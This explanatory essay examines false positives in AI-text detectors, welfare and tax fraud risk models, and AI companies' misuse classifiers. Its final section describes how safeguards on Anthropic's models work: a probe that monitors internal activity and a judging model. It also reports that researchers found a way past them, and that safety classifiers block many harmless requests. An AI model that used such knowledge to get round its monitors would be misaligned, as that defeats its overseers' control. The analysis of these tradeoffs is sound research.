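A text detector has less to go on than an exam monitor, because it sees only the finished essay. Many detectors have relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. After "a cup of", for example, "tea" is likely and "gravel" is not. For a text with tokens d₁ to d_N, the average surprise, or entropy, is

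H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁),

and the perplexity is e^H. If the model gave every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports average entropies for a large Czech collection that correspond to a perplexity of about 8.5 for AI-written texts and 27 for human ones. A simple detector flags any text with perplexity below a threshold.

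But people also write predictably. Someone writing in a second language may know fewer words and rely on common phrases. Formal genres also make wording more predictable. Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, had a perplexity of about 10, compared with 24 for essays by Czech schoolchildren. Low perplexity is therefore evidence of predictable wording, which is much weaker evidence of AI use in some kinds of human writing than in others.

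### Second-language writers

Liang and colleagues (2023) brought this problem to public attention with *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays, which had low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording.

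The two groups of essay writers differed in ways besides their first language, including their ages and the tasks they were given, so it's hard to say how much of the gap came from writing in a second language. Whatever the cause, more than half of the honest TOEFL writers would still have come under suspicion.

Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a recent commercial detector, on the same essays. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, so this is a large improvement, but almost one in four is still far too many for a tool whose results can start a disciplinary case. Perplexity no longer seems to be the reason, since Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with it.

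The study mainly concerns Czech, where the pattern was different. Essays by people learning Czech had a higher perplexity (about 32) than essays by native schoolchildren (24). Learners' smaller vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, but their grammatical errors make it less so. Al Ali and colleagues think errors matter more in Czech because its words have so many endings.

Tests of three detectors on the Czech essays found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of 100 essays by learners and 1% of 100 by native schoolchildren. Among essays by more advanced writers, it wrongly flagged one of 29 by native writers and none of 29 by non-native writers. These samples are large enough to rule out a gap like the one Liang and colleagues found, but distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take roughly 2,300 essays per group.

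One detector that the researchers trained themselves at first appeared biased against learners, wrongly flagging 48% of their essays and 28% of native writers' essays. The researchers then discovered that the native writers' essays contained non-breaking spaces, an unusual invisible character that the detector associated with human writing. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false-positive rate for native writers rose to 58%. The native writers' apparent advantage had come from how their essays were typed or stored.

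### What happens when an editor improves the English

Comparing different writers leaves room for such accidents. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided the problem by comparing two versions of the same document. They ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 texts by non-native English writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, and on the versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. About 105,000 documents dated from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers treated any flag on these as false. The table shows the results for eight detectors.

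| Detector | Original documents flagged | Edited documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A native editor's corrections reduced false flags from MAGE but increased them from Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which suggests that not all detectors penalize non-native English. Editing by a paid professional or a fluent friend may therefore lower a student's risk of being falsely flagged by one detector and raise it with another. The four detectors that rely most directly on word probabilities flagged almost every text, edited or not.

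The range from 0% to 100% is partly due to how Park and colleagues set up the test. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, although the best threshold differs between detectors. A detector that flags every human document at 0.5 could still be useful at a higher threshold if it gives AI-written documents higher scores. The study also had no matching set of AI-written documents, so it can't show whether the detectors with few false positives catch much AI text.

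Every writer in the study was non-native, so the false-positive rates cannot show whether native and non-native writers are flagged at different rates. Park and colleagues also did not test any commercial detectors. One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and teachers have said that people mistook their writing for AI text. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared Reddit posts from forums for autistic people with posts on similar personal subjects from general forums, about 60,000 posts in all. A detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autistic forums and 1.5% of the others. It flagged shorter posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on excerpts of exactly 300 words and found rates of 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of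 about five posts per thousand.

The difference was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence about students today. OpenAI built the detector in 2019 to recognize text from its early model GPT-2. Posts on Reddit are much less formal than essays, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from the forum each person posted in. Some of the later posts may also contain AI text, in which case flagging them could have been correct.

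Perplexity doesn't explain the difference either, since it was about the same in both groups, or slightly higher in the posts from autism forums. Even the overall false positive rate is uncertain. A detector from the same OpenAI project flagged 93% of human-written documents in Park and colleagues' test, so the type of text, or how researchers process the scores, can change the rate by far more than the difference between the two groups of posts.

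Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers said so. The survey relies on students' own accounts, and teachers can accuse students without using a detector, so it can't show whether software, teachers or both caused the difference.

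### Commercial detectors and the false-positive cap

Schools are more likely to pay for a detector than to download one from a research project. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older free one on 1,992 human-written passages, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés from before 2020. They also had four AI models write matching passages. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors made the following mistakes.

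| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The commercial detectors wrongly flagged far fewer texts than the free one, but they were less accurate on short texts. For example, when Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds separately for each genre, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged about 80 words.

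Jabarian and Imas also proposed a way to choose between detectors, which they call a policy cap. An institution first decides the largest share of human-written texts it is prepared to flag, such as 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's threshold until the false-positive rate on a relevant sample is no higher than that, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. This avoids the problem that a score of 0.9 may mean different things from different companies. The institution must also state openly how many false accusations it will accept.

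They recommend a strict cap on the rate of false flags in education. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. It also met a cap of 0.01%, but this is weak evidence because the test had only 1,992 human passages. A rate of 0.01% would be a fifth of one passage, so any detector that flagged none of them would pass. An institution would need about 30,000 human texts with no false flags to be reasonably sure that a detector met that cap.

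Students who try to avoid detection are harder to catch. After Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a paid tool that rewrites AI text to sound human, GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. If a school uses a detector that such tools can fool, students willing to pay may escape detection, while honest students whose style the detector mistakes for AI writing are still at risk of being flagged.

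### What zero errors in 495 passages can show

A newer test by the research group Epoch AI used the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each from blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. In Jabarian and Imas's test, where more than half of the passages came from novels, it had wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the passages. A detector's low error rate may therefore not hold for a different version or a different set of texts.

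All three detectors caught almost all AI text written from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI gave the models five passages by an author and told them to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

A detector that makes no errors in a test can still have a false-positive rate above zero. If it wrongly flags a share p of human passages, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags none of 495 human passages is (1 − p)^495. For p = 0.6%, or 6 in every 1,000 passages, this chance is about 5%. At a university that checks 50,000 honest essays a year, a 0.6% false-positive rate would produce 300 false flags.

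The true limit is higher than 0.6%, because the mistakes may not be independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors, and a detector that misjudges one passage by an author may well misjudge the others. If all five passages by an author always received the same verdict, the test would provide only as much information as 99 independent passages, and a false-positive rate of 3% could easily go unnoticed. The authors were also well-known writers and scientists, whose prose may be easier to recognize as human than a first-year student's.

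In the tests of research abstracts described earlier, Pangram flagged about 15% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but it flagged none of Epoch AI's 165 scientific passages from before 2022. Al Ali and colleagues similarly found that Plagramme flagged 4% of Czech thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT and 11% of those from after it. Many of the flags on recent abstracts may therefore be correct, though abstracts are also shorter and more formulaic than Epoch AI's passages.

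### Which students the averages leave out

Jabarian and Imas report error rates by genre and length, and Epoch AI reports them by genre, but neither compares writers by first language. Al Ali and colleagues do so for a commercial detector, with reassuring results in Czech and worrying ones in English. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, found in its own comparison a significant difference between native and non-native English writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. An independent test of current detectors on longer English essays by both groups would be more convincing than a vendor's own figures.

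A cap on the overall false-positive rate does not prevent large differences between groups. Suppose that 5% of a university's students write in a second language, and that a detector wrongly flags 8% of their honest essays but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is just under 0.5%, so the detector stays within Jabarian and Imas's cap even though second-language writers are 80 times as likely to be falsely flagged.

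The university could apply the cap to each group separately. To be reasonably sure that a detector met a 0.5% cap for second-language writers, it would need to test the detector on about 600 of their essays, each known to be a different student's own work, and get no flags. Al Ali and colleagues had 91 TOEFL essays, and Plagramme flagged 21 of them.

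## Who is wrongly selected for fraud investigation?

Tax offices and benefit agencies receive far more returns and claims than they can check, and some use risk models to decide which to investigate. Investigations in the Netherlands, Sweden, the UK and the United States have found that these models select some groups much more often than others. Some of the differences come from inaccurate models or doubtful training data. The best-documented difference, in American tax audits, depends heavily on which kind of underpayment the tax agency chose to look for.

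### When staff numbers set the threshold

A risk model scores every claim. If the agency has enough staff to investigate 2,000 claims, it investigates the 2,000 with the highest scores. The threshold is then the lowest score among those 2,000, and it changes whenever the agency gains or loses investigators.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 claims are incorrect, and an agency investigates the 2,000 claims that its model scores highest, of which 60% are incorrect. Investigators will find 1,200 incorrect claims and investigate 800 innocent people, a false-positive rate of 0.84%. If the agency doubles its staff, it will also investigate the next 2,000 claims, of which perhaps only 30% are incorrect. Investigators will then find 1,800 incorrect claims in total but investigate 2,200 innocent people, and the false-positive rate will rise to 2.3%. An innocent person's risk of being investigated will have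 almost tripled, although neither the model nor anyone's behavior has changed.

No one in this example has weighed the harm of a needless investigation against the harm of missed fraud. An agency could give investigators other work once the remaining claims look sound, but savings targets discourage this. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, under a program called Targeted Case Review. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) describes a plan to reach 5,930 full-time reviewers by March 2025 and save £13.6 billion by March 2030. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims that reviewers checked in 2024–25 were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%. Four out of five reviews found nothing wrong, and some of the incorrect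 claims will have been honest mistakes.

If the number of investigations is fixed, an agency that investigates fewer people in one group will investigate more people in others, and some of those additional people will be innocent.

### What an investigation costs an innocent person

A fraud check can itself do harm, although agencies often point out that a flag only starts the check and a person makes the final decision. Welfare investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) typically freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds during an audit. In the UK, an officer of the welfare charity Z2K told the Big Issue that Universal Credit reviews can leave claims suspended for months.

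*DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (Disability News Service, 2026) describes a claimant whom DWP reviewed repeatedly despite knowing about her history of suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how common such harm is, and the first empirical study of these reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), draws on only 22 interviews. A one-day delay and a suspension of several months count equally in a false-positive rate, so two groups with equal rates may still suffer very different harm.

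### Dutch and Swedish precedents

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. Its risk model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system that combined data from many public bodies to identify likely fraud. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked, and did not base its ruling on measured error rates.

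Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. According to *Rotterdam Risk Score*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED used freedom of information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model. They found that gender and language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity, appeared to affect a person's score. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the burden fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have identified the problem before using the model by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare.

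Anyone with a copy of a model can invent two claimants who differ in one characteristic and compare their scores. This shows which characteristics raise suspicion, but calculating a false-positive rate also requires knowing which real claimants were innocent. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

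Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select parents for checks when they claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people with low incomes and people without a university degree. The agency had also investigated some claimants at random, so the reporters could examine the model's errors as well as its scores.

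### How Amsterdam defined fairness

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Staff had been reading applications and passing doubtful ones to investigators. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this screening, cause fewer investigations and find a higher share of applications that deserved rejection. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which stated gender or ethnic background. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56, a threshold set in advance, rather than flagging a fixed number of applications.

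The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documentation. Privacy law prevented it from sharing the real data, so the city ran the journalists' tests on that data itself. The results for the original model depend heavily on which measure is used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
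| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of innocent applicants | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags against non-Dutch applicants were more reliable, but innocent non-Dutch applicants were flagged at 1.7 times the rate of innocent Dutch applicants. The same figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation. Those base rates alone would produce a ratio of 1.67 under Chouldechova's identity, which accounts for almost the whole gap.

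That is a good defense of the model only if the base rates are right. The base rates came from past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation, so label bias may account for part of the difference.

Amsterdam chose to equalize the third measure in the table, which Lighthouse Reports calls the "false positive share". The city wanted to spread the burden of being investigated without cause evenly across groups. It rejected the second measure, the share of flags that are wrong, as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

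Unlike the false-positive rate, the false-positive share divides by everyone in the group, including violators. A group with a higher proportion of violators has proportionally fewer innocent members, so the same share means a greater risk for each innocent person. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in both groups, the false-positive rate would still have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for the others. The two measures are almost the same when violations are rare, but about half of the applicants in this data counted as violators.

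### Reweighting the data and testing it on real applicants

Before using Smart Check, Amsterdam ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The human screening that Smart Check was meant to replace had different biases. Staff wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently wrongly investigated people with a non-Dutch nationality less often than people with only Dutch nationality.

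The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among applications labeled as deserving investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. It did the opposite among applications labeled as sound. A model trained on this data was less likely to associate a non-Western background with a suspicious application.

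On the test data, the reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the two groups' flags became less equally reliable, and the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, grew. A more accurate model can reduce several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorems when it writes that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

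In summer 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The earlier pattern reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. Smart Check also led to more investigations than the old process, but each investigation was about as likely to find a problem as before. The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

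A badly chosen threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", but the human process had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If 7% was close to the true rate and the evidence otherwise meant the same thing, an application with a score of 56% had less than a 10% chance of deserving investigation. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations.

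The reversal is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed, the reweighting may have overcorrected, or chance may have played a part. If 25% of men and 30.5% of women were wrongly flagged, a relative difference of 22%, an auditor would need about 1,000 people of each sex to detect it reliably. The pilot lasted about three months and may not have had that many. The city also couldn't tell whether staff would have done better on the same applications, because the model had completely replaced their screening.

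I think Amsterdam's experience suggests that a city should test a correction on new applicants before relying on it, and keep some of them under the old process for comparison. It is weaker evidence that a fair model is impossible, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

DWP has used a similar model for several years to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments that claimants later repay. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred different groups in the year to March 2025, and how often an employee then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group.

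| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Ages 45–54 | Ages 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | Other claimants | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP regards a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This resembles Gaebler and Goel's test for a double standard, and the model fails it for people aged 45 and over. It refers them more often than people aged 35 to 44, but its referrals are less often right. Higher fraud rates among older claimants would not normally produce that pattern. (The figures for people aged 66 and over are even more extreme, at 49 times the referral rate, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

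The result for non-UK nationals is different. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were about equally reliable for both groups, as one would expect if more of the requests from non-UK nationals were fraudulent. DWP warns against drawing that conclusion because fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Someone using a false identity may appear in the data as a non-UK national, and genuine applicants who resemble that identity will then come under suspicion.

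DWP's comparison does not say how often honest people are referred, but its figures allow a rough answer. If r is a group's relative likelihood of referral, q the relative likelihood that a referral is correct, and c the share of correct referrals in the comparison group, then the group's relative likelihood of a wrong referral is

r × (1 − qc) / (1 − c).

The assessment gives no value for c, but whatever c is, the ratio is at least 2.27 for non-UK nationals and at least 2.8 for people aged 55 to 65. The rates compared here are calculated over all requests, as in Amsterdam's measure. If fraud is rare, these ratios are close to ratios of false-positive rates.

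The formula shows that couples are more likely than single claimants to be wrongly referred if more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants are correct, even though the model refers couples less often. DWP's test does not detect this problem, and DWP counts the result for couples as good because both figures are below 1.

These calculations assume that employees never wrongly refuse an honest request. DWP tries to reduce the risk of wrongful refusals by mixing in randomly chosen low-risk requests and not telling employees which requests the model rated as risky.

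### Whether the advances model is worth its errors

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using the model. Its two main reasons were that honest people whose requests were referred and then approved typically waited only one extra day for their money, and that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. DWP did promise to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

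The one-day delay is a median, so up to half of these people may have waited longer. The median also excludes honest people whose requests were refused. If the random sample represents all requests, a model that is 2.9 times as good as random selection catches a share of fraud 2.9 times the share of requests it refers. For example, if it refers 5% of requests, it catches about 15% of the fraud.

The direct savings are small. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official to MPs, Schofield (2025) puts them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. He argues that wider improvements in DWP's controls have prevented much more fraud, but says DWP has no formal program of random checks to measure exactly how many advance requests are fraudulent.

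There is now less information about which groups are affected. An internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In the 2025 assessment, age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP measured. There are no results by race or sex because too few of the people referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions.

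The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality. It closed the matter in August 2026 after DWP gave assurances that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, according to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The model could still refer non-UK nationals more often if it uses other information correlated with nationality.

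In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". She gave none of the requested figures and did not mention the advances model. Her reply may be literally accurate, since that model sends requests for early payments to an employee for a decision rather than sending whole claims to fraud investigators, but this can still delay a person's payment.

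The following month, officials told MPs about a limited live test of a model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for review. DWP said staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Targeted Case Review had already covered more than a million claims by March 2025, so a model that selected claims for it could affect far more people than the advances model's small savings suggest.

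### Estimating race in American tax audits

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so for a long time no one could measure how often it audited Black taxpayers. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated this from 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits. They first calculated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name (F), surname (S) and neighborhood (G). If B = 1 means that the taxpayer is Black, Bayes' rule gives

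P(B = 1 | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | B = 1) × P(S | B = 1) × P(G | B = 1) × P(B = 1).

They calculated the same product for B = 0 and scaled the two results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true, but a version that used only neighborhoods gave similar results.

The researchers then estimated the gap in two ways. One method counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups and so understates the gap. The other fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names or neighborhoods are audited more for other reasons, such as low income. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The researchers checked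 this reasoning with about 2.5 million tax records that they matched to North Carolina voters, most of whom had stated their race.

The IRS audited about 0.54% of all returns, and the two methods estimate the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers at 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. By the more cautious method, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Software selects most of these returns for audit without using race.

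### Choosing what the model should look for

Black EITC claimants underpaid somewhat more tax on average, but the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of ranking EITC returns while keeping the number of audits the same. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoid the selective labels problem.

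| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main program for auditing EITC claimants looks for overclaimed credits, and a simulated model with the same goal produced a disparity close to the real one. A model trained to predict all underpaid tax produced a disparity in the opposite direction.

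Audits that target overclaimed credits select different people than audits that target the largest underpayments. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, a mistake found on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates among Black taxpayers contribute to this gap, because unmarried partners who share a home often can't claim each other's children. The largest underpayments come from people, disproportionately non-Black, who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. They can underpay by more because hidden income has no limit, while an overclaimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit.

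Who gets audited also depends on what the model predicts. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 underpayment and another has a 30% chance of a $10,000 underpayment. A model that predicts whether there is any underpayment ranks the first return higher, while a model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because its expected underpayment is $3,000 rather than $450. An earlier version of *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* found that trying to minimize audits that uncover nothing also tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. An agency that tries to avoid auditing innocent people may therefore widen the racial gap by concentrating on small but likely underpayments.

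Prediction errors add to the gap. Even if the IRS pursued only overclaimed credits, perfect information would lower the audit rate for Black claimants from 2.84% to 2.31%. The researchers suspect that the available data, such as child custody records, are less informative for some groups.

These are audit rates rather than false-positive rates. In the simulation, 89% of the returns selected for predicted overclaims contained some underpayment, so the disparity mostly reflects which violators the agency pursues. Real audits may be less reliable. The IRS conducts most of them by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. An eligible parent who misses the letter can then appear in the records as having claimed too much.

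Staff capacity helps explain why the IRS might prefer the narrower goal. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Ranking returns by total underpayment would raise the share of EITC audits that examine these business returns from 3% to 93%. The average underpayment found would rise from about $6,000 to $10,000, which far exceeds the added cost. But the agency would need more trained examiners and might have to conduct fewer audits at first.

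### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, after an earlier version of the study appeared, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial work supported the finding that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits and test changes to how it selects returns.

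Fewer audits would spare many low-income taxpayers a frozen refund, but might not make selection more equal. If the IRS had halved its EITC audits in 2014 and selected returns the same way, it would have audited 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others, still a ratio of 2.9. Only audit rates by race for later years can show whether the new selection methods have narrowed the gap.

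## Who is wrongly blocked by systems that watch for misuse of AI models?

AI companies screen requests to their models for signs of misuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. This screening most often wrongly flags people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, especially biologists and security researchers. At least one freely available screening model also flags far more harmless requests in South and Southeast Asian languages than in English. Outsiders know much less about commercial systems. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published refusal rates that combine seven languages and give no breakdown by country, dialect or profession.

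### From a flagged request to a weaker model

A classifier scores each request and often the model's reply. If the score is above a threshold, the company may refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, warn the user or close the account.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and offers the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes the cybersecurity safeguards. A simple program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity and picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation.

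Most blocked requests go to a less capable Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back.

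Getting a weaker answer is a milder penalty than being investigated for fraud. But Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything, including requests that trigger the biology classifier. It explains that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it does this, but does not give the rates.

### Why rare catastrophes lead to many false positives

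Suppose that a needless block does harm c, that answering a dangerous request does expected harm L, and that a request has probability p of being dangerous. Blocking it reduces expected harm if pL > (1 − p)c, or

p > c / (c + L).

If answering a dangerous request is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Almost all the requests it blocks may then be harmless.

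Suppose 100 of 100 million requests are dangerous. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 100,000. At a lower threshold, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%, or about 5 million. The lower threshold therefore blocks about 544,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it catches. It is still better if answering a dangerous request does more than about 544,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Sending blocked users to a capable model makes each wrongful block less harmful, which also justifies accepting more of them.

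Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, and calls them a "safety margin". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected many false positives, but it thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that building more precise safeguards first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

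The argument depends on how much harm a block prevents. If a weaker model would give the same answer, L is close to zero. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Yet Anthropic found that several less capable models could produce the same results as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. So the additional false positives seem to have come with little added protection in this case, though Anthropic made the change while US export controls kept the model offline.

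A very low classifier threshold also affects professions very differently, because a request's topic may be enough to exceed it. A virologist may trigger the classifier with most work questions, while a literary translator may never trigger it at work. The false-positive rate could be near 100% in one profession and near zero in another, which is an extreme case of infra-marginality.

### What the published error rates leave out

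When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. That figure is a poor measure of how often switches happened to the people most at risk of being wrongly blocked. If biologists and security researchers accounted for 4% of sessions, every one of their sessions could have included a switch.

The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects on Anthropic's consumer website, where standing instructions make it more cautious, and none through the company's programming interface. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused 1.54% on the website. The test covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but Anthropic reports only the combined rate. If each language had the same number of requests, 0.34% overall could mean 2.4% in one language and zero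 in the other six.

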